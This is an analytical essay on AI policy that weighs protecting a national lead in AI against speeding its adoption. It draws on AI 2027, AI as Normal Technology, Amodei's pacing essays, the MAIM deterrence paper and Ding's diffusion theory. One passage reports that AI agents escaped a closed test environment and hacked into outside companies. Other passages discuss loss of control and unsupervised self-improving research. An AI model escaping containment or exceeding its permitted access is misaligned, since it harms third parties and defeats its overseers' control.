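# Protecting a Lead or Speeding Adoption: AI Policy Under Intelligence-Explosion and Diffusion Scenarios

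## Two beliefs about what drives AI's effect on national power

Artificial intelligence (AI) can add to a country's power by strengthening its armed forces and cyber operations, speeding up its science, raising its economic output and making other countries dependent on its systems. How large these effects will be and who will gain from them depend on how the technology develops, and specialists hold two different beliefs about that. Some expect the decisive events to take place inside a handful of companies, once AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up so sharply that a small lead becomes a commanding one. Others expect power to shift over years or decades towards the countries whose firms, agencies and workers use AI most widely.

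*The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, shows why the difference matters for middle powers. The United States and China dominate the field. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of how effectively the processors behind AI work together) and China had about 15 percent. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. If they are right, they can compete. But if advanced models can help build their own successors, Segal writes, the gap could widen so much that the middle powers never catch up.

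### Two scenarios and their drivers

A scenario is a detailed account of a possible future. Its driver is the process that causes most of its later events. Two works from April 2025, both read more widely than their authors expected, have opposite drivers.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks, while a Chinese rival tries to keep up, partly by theft. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly however fast the laboratories move. They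 count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term includes technologies with major effects.

The Chinese company in *AI 2027* trails OpenBrain by about six months in mid-2026. If automated research compresses years of progress into months, that lag could leave the follower years behind, measured at the old pace of research. If AI's benefits take decades to spread through an economy, the lag hardly matters, and a country loses far more by training its workforce badly. The importance of model theft also depends on which view is right. In *AI 2027*, a stolen copy of OpenBrain's early-2026 system could let China do its own AI research nearly 50 percent faster. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the thief would still have to build useful products and get people to change how they work.

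Undisputed facts are also consistent with both readings. AI researchers already use AI in their own work. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some observers see this as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others compare it to digital spreadsheets replacing paper.

Neither work should be given more weight than its authors give it. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to think through, even when any particular one is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome and decline to put probabilities on it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap for readers interested in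 national power.

### The terms of the dispute

The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the few developers that build them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, without a threshold for size or training effort, and notes that the boundary moves as the technology progresses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an even looser description, "particularly capable general-purpose AI". A rule written for "frontier systems" therefore covers different systems each year unless it sets a numerical threshold.

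*Compute* means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and experiment on them. Training produces the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the weights are a file, so the finished model can be copied cheaply. Compute calls for a different kind of protection because it is bulky and a government can count it.

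*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed meaning, and some disputes about when it will arrive are really about the definition. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay that the two rival camps wrote together later in 2025, offers a usable one. It defines "strong AGI" as AI systems that can learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best humans, and that do virtually everything humans do faster and more cheaply. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field.

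An *intelligence explosion* is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that AI itself brings about. The computer scientist I. J. Good used the phrase in 1964, when he wrote that such an explosion would follow once people built a machine smarter than a human. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines it as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Its 22 authors, who include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, call the evidence preliminary. The *explosion view* is the belief that automating AI research could have this effect, and that it therefore matters greatly who leads at that moment. The view has a following among people who build AI systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews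 with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, reports that many in the field expect AI to outdo all earlier technological revolutions. It attributes that expectation to the idea that AI will automate AI research.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through a society. Narayanan and Kapoor place it after invention, innovation and adoption. Invention yields a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a tool that drafts contracts. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use that product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, often with changes to organisations, norms and laws. Counting users can mislead because it doesn't measure how much they use the technology. According to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but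 they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. The *diffusion view* is the belief that AI changes national power mainly as it spreads through firms, agencies and the workforce, over years or decades. It draws on the work of Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries differ greatly in their capacity to spread innovations and that this difference affects their power.

### Two families of policy

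People usually attach a set of policies to each belief. Lead-protection policies keep rivals behind, or keep frontier work secure and supervised. Adoption policies get existing AI used well and widely.

| Family | Instrument | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lead protection | Chip export controls | Forbid or license the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment to make them, to chosen countries |
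| Lead protection | Weight and data-centre security | Protects models and the machines that hold them against spies, criminals and disloyal staff |
| Lead protection | Reporting and audit of laboratories | Obliges frontier developers to disclose what they are building and to let outsiders check it |
| Adoption | Procurement reform | Lets public agencies buy AI products faster and with less paperwork |
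| Adoption | Workforce training | Teaches employees and officials to use AI and to judge its output |
| Adoption | Regulatory clearance | Removes or clarifies rules that keep firms from using AI |
| Adoption | Support for smaller firms | Gives businesses without technical staff money, advice or access to computing |

The table leaves out a lot of variation. Security, for example, varies by degree. *AI 2027* uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 2 stops only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups, level 3 stops leading crime syndicates and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attacks by states. In the story, OpenBrain has reached level 3 when Chinese intelligence steals its best model in under two hours, taking it in small pieces from about 25 servers.

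Reporting and audit fit the first family less neatly than the other two instruments because they do nothing directly to keep a foreign rival behind. Chan and colleagues want governments to learn, among other things, what fraction of research contributions AI systems produce, how fast algorithms improve and which incidents involve a company's internal systems. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside certain companies, and compare this to the supervision of nuclear plants and banks. They are as concerned about humans losing control of the systems as about the contest between states, and some of their proposals, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, could reduce the leading country's lead. Staying ahead and staying in control are compatible aims only if one assumes that a secure lead gives a country time to be cautious.

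Regulation can sometimes speed the adoption of a technology. Small drones spread quickly in the United States after the Federal Aviation Administration regulated them in 2016, because operators finally knew what the law required. Narayanan and Kapoor, who give this example, argue that a government does not have to choose between regulation and diffusion.

The two families of policy also target different organisations. Lead protection applies to a few chipmakers, data-centre operators and laboratories, most of them private. Segal puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, so a government that wants to shape frontier work has to do so largely through private companies. Adoption policies have to reach a vast number of employers, schools and public offices, each with its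 own practices and software.

### Why the question is one of priority

Governments can pursue both families of policy at once, and are unlikely to drop either one. The beliefs affect which one they put first when resources are short.

Attention is perhaps the scarcest of these resources. Chan and colleagues want preparation for an intelligence explosion to be an urgent priority up to the highest levels of government. In *AI 2027*, AI climbs from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities after officials see what a new model can do in cyberwarfare, which pushes other issues down. Inspectors who trace smuggled chips need budgets and technical skill, and agencies that want to deploy AI compete for people with the same skill. Chips are scarce too, and processors running research experiments cannot serve hospitals or tax offices at the same time. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models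 in-house for research, which is rational on the explosion view, but on the diffusion view a model that nobody outside the company can use adds little to national power.

Electricity is a partial exception because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a more reliable grid helps with both training models and using them every day, though officials must still decide whose connection comes first. Political capital is harder to use for both, since a government that uses it up on one contested measure may lack it for the next. In 2024, opposition to California's AI safety bill united previously scattered sceptics, some from companies with an interest in the outcome and others scholars who thought the state was exceeding its authority.

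Besides competing for resources, some measures work against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor class export controls, licences for developers and bans on publishing weights as nonproliferation, which tries to reduce risk by limiting who has dangerous capabilities. They write that such measures might help contain a superintelligence but also concentrate the market, so that many applications share the weaknesses of a few models. Conversely, publishing a model's weights lets small firms and foreign researchers build on it cheaply, but also gives the weights to every rival. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a compromise is unlikely to work. That seems right for open weights, where publication cannot be undone, but too strong for the many measures that involve no such conflict. They themselves consider one of these, transparency, helpful in any case.

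### From belief to policy

The link between each belief and a particular policy needs to be tested. An intelligence explosion seems to call for export controls and locked-down laboratories, and slow diffusion for training and better procurement, but the choice also depends on at least two other questions, whether the policy works and what its drawbacks are. Someone convinced that an explosion is coming may still think chip controls are too easily evaded to matter, and someone who thinks diffusion decides everything may doubt that governments can do much to speed it up.

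Writers on both sides support policies that their beliefs would not lead readers to expect. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion very seriously, yet they ask governments to bring AI safely into their own policy work, which is an adoption policy, and to consider international agreements to pace development, which is not a plan for winning a race. In the Asterisk essay, the *AI 2027* team agrees that the diffusion of AI through the economy is generally good, while Narayanan and Kapoor agree that independent auditors should examine frontier systems and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

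These two beliefs are not the only possible ones. They partly answer different questions, one about how fast AI methods improve and the other about how fast those improvements change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument for slow effects would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so a person can expect an intelligence explosion in the laboratory and a slow response outside it. A person can also expect AI to surpass humans early in a few fields, such as cyber operations and mathematics, and much later in the rest, which Chan and colleagues mention as one way society might get more time. In that case, a lead could matter a great deal to an intelligence agency and very little to a manufacturer.

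The joint essay narrows the disagreement further. Both teams hold that AI will behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They disagree about whether a laboratory can build it. The *AI 2027* team thinks one can, and that progress will accelerate dramatically when AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. Dates vary even within the *AI 2027* team. When the team published, it considered 2027 the most likely year, but the median estimates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint essay, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

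## The case for protecting a lead

People who hold the explosion view want to protect a lead of a few months because automated research could make it much larger. Their argument holds only if automated research speeds up further research and the leader can keep others from using the results.

### How automated research could feed on itself

Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, training data and code behind AI systems. A better algorithm can be used in further research almost immediately, while a better chip takes years of manufacturing and construction. In the loop they describe, AI systems add to the effective research workforce as they get better at research, and that larger workforce builds better AI systems, which expand it further.

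AI could supply a research workforce far larger than the thousands of people frontier companies employ. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and OpenAI alone has the computing capacity to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues widen to between 2 million and 200 million to allow for error. The estimate assumes future AI that works at expert level and costs no more to run than today's models.

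Adding researchers does not always speed up progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, where λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They assume that, once AI does all the research, the effective workforce grows in proportion to A, the quality of AI software. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is below 1, the growing workforce cannot make up for the growing difficulty, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner.

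Chan and colleagues use 2025 estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Averaging the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes about 4.5 months, based on how fast software improvements now raise training efficiency. At these rates, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months.

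| Value of r | Time for the ninth doubling | Time for all nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 39 months | 12.5 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.39 | 2 weeks | 17 months |

The 17-month figure is Chan and colleagues' result. The other entries were calculated with their formula, with the values of λ and β swapped in the first row.

The central estimates are less certain than they look. Their 90 percent credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. The data are therefore compatible with progress that fades in two of the three subfields. The data also come from years when compute grew quickly, and if some of the apparent gains from better software came from more compute, r is lower than estimated. But r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out gains from refining a model after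 its main training run. The formula cannot be taken literally for long, because it gives infinite progress about two months after the tenfold mark, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is impossible.

### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues consider four frictions, and r captures only diminishing returns. Another is a shortage of compute for experiments or data for training. Limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028, so developers let models learn from their own attempts. This works well in mathematics and coding, where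 a computer can check the answer, but may work less well in biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate and delay the rest. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this, but there is no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Finally, some steps take time. A frontier training run can last three months or more. At ten times today's pace, three months would correspond to two and a half years of progress. Developers can avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, though it is unclear how much progress this allows.

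The tenfold pace therefore depends on r staying high and the other three frictions proving weak. Chan and colleagues give no probability for this scenario, but they want governments to prepare for it.

### What a few months could become

Suppose a rival's best system is four months behind the leader's. This is realistic, since China's top models are several months or more behind American ones, according to an analysis of US and Chinese strategy from Brookings, a Washington think tank. If the leader's research then runs ten times faster while the rival still reaches each milestone four calendar months later, the leader makes ten months' worth of progress at today's pace in the first month, and the rival makes one. The gap grows from four months' worth of progress to 13. After four months it is 40 months' worth, or more than three years.

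The gap then stops growing, because the rival accelerates too. If the rival never accelerates, it falls another nine months behind every month, and after a year the gap exceeds nine years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to say that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

The example holds only if the rival stays four months behind. A rival that can copy the leader's methods, from published papers or by studying its products, needs less time for each step. One that steals the finished model closes the gap at once. If both sides automate their research on the same date, the rival remains four months' worth of progress behind, but it can cover that distance in 12 days. A lead is also less useful if progress soon reaches a ceiling, because the rival reaches it four months later.

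A lead in AI capability brings power only when someone uses the better systems. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027* argue that this can happen before the whole economy adopts AI. They expect research to become self-improving within two to ten years, and they care most about adoption by the laboratories themselves, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use AI, so they can apply a new model to research immediately. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But they accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since physical experiments and supply chains take time.

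### From the mechanism to policy

Chips determine how many automated researchers a developer can run and how many experiments those researchers can carry out. On the estimate above, a rival with a tenth of OpenAI's capacity could run the equivalent of 2 million researchers to OpenAI's 20 million, even with identical software. This is the reasoning behind export controls. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate's foreign relations committee that China invests heavily in energy, talent and compute, but meaningfully lags only in compute, because it cannot make enough advanced chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes the same position in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny both to adversaries. Anthropic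 has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, so its account of what limits them needs checking against other evidence.

The case for chip controls does not depend entirely on expecting an intelligence explosion. If a shortage of compute severely limits research, an explosion becomes less likely, but each chip a rival fails to obtain then slows its progress more.

The case for security starts from the fact that anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series of June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected automated AI researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He warned that a rival who stole these automated researchers at the outset could start its own intelligence explosion and wipe out the American lead. *AI 2027*, published a year later, includes such a theft in its story.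 Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale.

Amodei wants frontier developers to meet strong standards for protecting model weights and test their defences regularly. He has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Security and chip controls support each other, because a thief with few chips can run only a few copies of a stolen model.

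Laboratory oversight is meant to let governments see progress inside AI companies. Companies use their best systems internally before releasing them, so research could speed up greatly without anyone outside noticing. A government would then not know how large its country's lead was, or that the time had come to protect it. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or do not specify what companies must disclose.

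Amodei's June proposal would require outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The framework Anthropic published with it, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

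### Winning or buying time

People who accept this reasoning still disagree about what a lead is for, and some want to use it to win. In June, Amodei said that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Three years is close to the 40 months in the example above, so on his reckoning a lead of a few months could become overwhelming in less than half a year. US President Donald Trump also wants to win, though that doesn't require believing in an intelligence explosion. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and his opposition to slowing development while China continues.

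*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a scenario, drawn from Aschenbrenner and Amodei, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of its development worldwide. Besides staying ahead, the government would have to keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war and keep control of the AI itself. It would then have to turn its superior AI into a decisive advantage without letting anyone seize power at home. Barnett and Scher consider the attempt unacceptably dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that treats loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Readers who think that outcome less likely will judge the attempt differently.

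A lead can also give developers time to work on safety, and Amodei put more weight on this purpose after the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave that incident and the growing role of AI in building AI as his reasons for slowing down. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could let developers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

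The size of a country's lead limits how much time it can gain in this way. A country can lose a year and still be first if it is two years ahead, but not if it is four months ahead. Amodei therefore combines slower development with restrictions on chips for China, stronger protection against theft and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China by more than the United States slows itself, but a lead of only months leaves little room for error.

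In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made a more specific proposal, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement. The initial waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Ninety days is three-quarters of a four-month lead. The company would lose less of its lead than that, because researchers could keep using older models, but the loss would recur with every major advance. Regulators could also block the training or internal use of a model, so the rules would apply to research that never leads to a public release.

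### Deterrence without a winner

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that any state would let a rival win. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so those states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage might start with spying and hidden interference with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, with missile strikes on data centres as a late resort. Burying the data centres could make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. If every state understands this, none should try to win outright.

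The same paper rejects the main alternatives. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. It also argues that a US government project to build superintelligence, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project, would be visible to satellites and invite attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal changes the purpose of lead-protection policies. Deterrence works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, and the United States and the Soviet Union followed similar reasoning when they agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues still want governments to track chips and protect model weights, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Barnett and Scher argue that security would then have to be strong enough to stop such groups but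 weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. Governments would also have to recognise a dangerous project in time, which is hard if the decisive acceleration lasts only months and takes place inside a company.

### Slowing down together, or stopping

A third group hopes to use the time before an explosion to agree on joint restraint. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,324 signatures by the count Willison quotes. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) gave the mistaken impression that they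 wanted to slow down immediately.

OpenAI backed the idea, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to strengthen its defences, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that slows down alone risks losing to those that do not, so the signatories turned to government. The AI commentator Zvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments that have not prepared in advance will be unable to coordinate, or will have to use much worse methods.

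The United States can prepare for an agreement with China while keeping its lead. A report on automated AI research from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends ways to maintain American leadership. It also recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Amodei's September plan likewise ends with an attempt to coordinate with China, at four levels ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

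A larger lead probably would not persuade China to agree. The New Indian Express column describes a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. That outcome disappears when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, but not when its chip supply shrinks. A model with four parameters cannot establish how Beijing would behave, but it shows a real weakness in plans that rely on pressure alone. The first public reactions were also discouraging. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American hegemony, and notes that Trump rejected a slowdown too.

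Verification would be difficult even between willing governments. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties limited, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a project's code on site and report only whether it complies, but they call the idea speculative.

Barnett and Scher want governments to go beyond pacing. They propose an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier development everywhere, followed by an international halt that might last decades. They compare the level of risk in this future with that in three others. In the table, lock-in means that a harmful order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

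| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and the halt scores well partly because they assume it happens. They accept that it would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. Enforcing a halt would also require control over chips, so chip controls could help to end the race, although many people favour them as a way to win it.

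Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and believes that developers can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi disputes the claim about safety and calls even Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate. If he is right, a lead held by the most careful company offers little protection.

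Chan and colleagues' three priorities are to see what is happening inside the laboratories, develop ways to steer and constrain it, and prepare society for the effects. They do not recommend chip export controls. To improve the estimates of r, they want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers. Their proposed constraints would apply to the leading country's own companies. Governments could require automated research to take place on isolated networks, or arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular workloads in an emergency. Preparation would include emergency plans and better medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks.

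They also see danger in a lead, since a rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind may strike first or threaten to. They do not assume that the leading government would use its new powers well. Its rules, if badly designed, could for example slow research at every company except one it favoured.

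## The case for speeding adoption

A better AI model adds nothing to a country's output until people use it, and supporters of the diffusion view think getting people to use it well is harder than building it. Their historical argument comes mainly from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines how industrial revolutions changed which country led the world economy.

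### Why breadth of use can outweigh invention

Ding's theory covers general-purpose technologies, which are useful in nearly every sector but produce benefits only as many sectors adopt them. Ding (2024) lists three features of these technologies in *China's AI Implementation Gap*: they keep improving over a long period, they are put to many different uses, and their benefits depend on further inventions in the industries that use them. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only after engineers improved power generation, factory owners reorganised their plants and manufacturers designed household appliances.

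A country that invents such a technology has therefore done only part of the work. Putting it to use in thousands of workplaces takes decades, and in that time other countries can learn the basic technique. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) cites an estimate that rich countries owe 93 percent of their productivity gains to knowledge that originated abroad. He argues that a country's ability to spread and use breakthroughs, which he calls diffusion capacity, can be a better guide to long-run growth than its ability to produce them, which he calls innovation capacity.

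An older theory holds that a country becomes a great power by gaining a near-monopoly in a *leading sector*, an important new industry of its time, such as textiles in the first industrial revolution or chemicals in the second. This implies that its government should fund advanced research, train the most gifted specialists and stop valuable inventions from leaking abroad. Ding's theory implies that the government should instead provide broad technical education and strengthen links between universities and firms.

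The two accounts often favour the same country. Ding accepts that an inventor has a head start in using its own invention, and that foreigners struggle to copy unwritten know-how. The forecasts differ when a country is much better at inventing than at spreading what it invents, which Ding calls a diffusion deficit. His example is the postwar Soviet Union, where analysts who concentrated on innovations overestimated the country's technological strength.

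### Three industrial revolutions

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review roundtable in *Asia Policy*, summarises and criticises the historical evidence. Ding argues that Britain led the first industrial revolution because mechanisation spread across many of its industries. Its trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures for people who wanted to learn the new techniques.

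In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany had the star scientists and a celebrated chemical industry, yet the United States took the economic lead from Britain. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Manufacturers in almost every American industry used them to make interchangeable parts, which workers could assemble without filing each piece to fit. The United States also used basic chemical processes in many more industries.

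In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries. According to the leading-sector account, this should have given Japan the economic lead, but it did not. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s. In Japan, computers improved service industries too little to raise productivity across the whole economy.

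The Japanese case is the most useful of the three because the two explanations predict opposite outcomes for it. The British case is less useful for distinguishing them because Britain also led in textiles and steam engines. Three revolutions are a small sample, and Ding knew how each one ended when he looked for its causes. He therefore also compares many more countries statistically to examine how training in software engineering relates to the spread of computers.

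### Ordinary engineers and China's weakness

Someone has to adapt a general-purpose technology to each industry that uses it, and a small group of brilliant researchers cannot do this for every steel mill and insurance office. Ding therefore stresses the number of engineers who can apply the technology competently. He calls the schools and training systems that produce them "GPT skill infrastructure" (GPT here means general-purpose technology and is unrelated to ChatGPT). Evening lectures once served this purpose, and computer science degrees do now.

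To see how China compares, Ding used the Global Innovation Index, the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking of countries' scientific and technological strength. He counted some of its measures, such as research spending by a country's top three firms, as signs of innovation capacity, and others, such as links between businesses and universities, as signs of diffusion capacity. In the 2020 index, China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the American 11.9. On diffusion it was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. Both countries rank lower on diffusion than on innovation, but the gap is about 33 places for China and 15 for the United States.

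Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, looks for causes in education. In 2018, China's public spending on education was a smaller share of its economy than in Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, while its share for research and development was far larger than theirs, possibly because education reforms take longer to show results. Ding argues that Chinese censorship and data rules also hinder adoption by making it hard for small businesses to use foreign cloud services and for developers to release language models to the public.

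This evidence is old and indirect. Ranks show the order of countries but not the distance between them, and the averages depend on which measures Ding assigned to which side. Ding also counts universities that employ at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 and China had 29. This count is a fair measure of where AI research takes place but a poor measure of how many ordinary engineers a country trains. Ding notes, too, that the gap between producing AI models and putting them to serious use is not unique to China.

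### Critics of the theory and Ding's reply

Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University, finds the history persuasive but doubts that governments can use it. They cannot reliably predict which technology will be general-purpose, and if green energy spreads more widely than AI, a country that has prepared for AI may have built the wrong institutions. The rewards also arrive decades after the decisions that produce them, too late to interest most politicians. Drezner also objects that the book contains little about the people who would lose from rapid diffusion.

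Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, object that Ding recognises a good training system by its results. They want him to specify beforehand which arrangements attract skilled teachers, update what students learn and connect universities with industry.

In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding concedes that he has not specified which training arrangements work. He is more confident that researchers can identify general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting how many patent classes use a new field's vocabulary. He says that, if the government fully carries them out, the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a US law to support chipmaking and research, would be evidence that politicians can think ahead. He otherwise considers it the policymakers' job to act on his findings.

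Ding also suggests why promoting adoption is politically hard. A policy that favours one key industry has a small group of obvious winners, whereas the benefits of diffusion are spread among people who may not know they are gaining. This would help explain why it is easier to organise support for a favoured industry than for a network of community colleges. But his reply gives governments little guidance on how to reach the goal he sets, a wide base of skills.

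David Kang of the University of Southern California explains Japan's failure to catch up with the United States differently. He says Japan had about a third of America's population in the 1990s, so it would have needed three times the American income per head to match the US economy. He blames its later stagnation on an unwillingness to reform. Ding replies that Japan had about half the US population, and that in the early 1990s its economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's, with income per head at about 85 percent. China's economy is at about 65 percent, so Japan was the closer challenger. Ding answers Kang's argument about size but not the one about reform, and the slow spread of computers may itself have resulted from Japan's reluctance to change.

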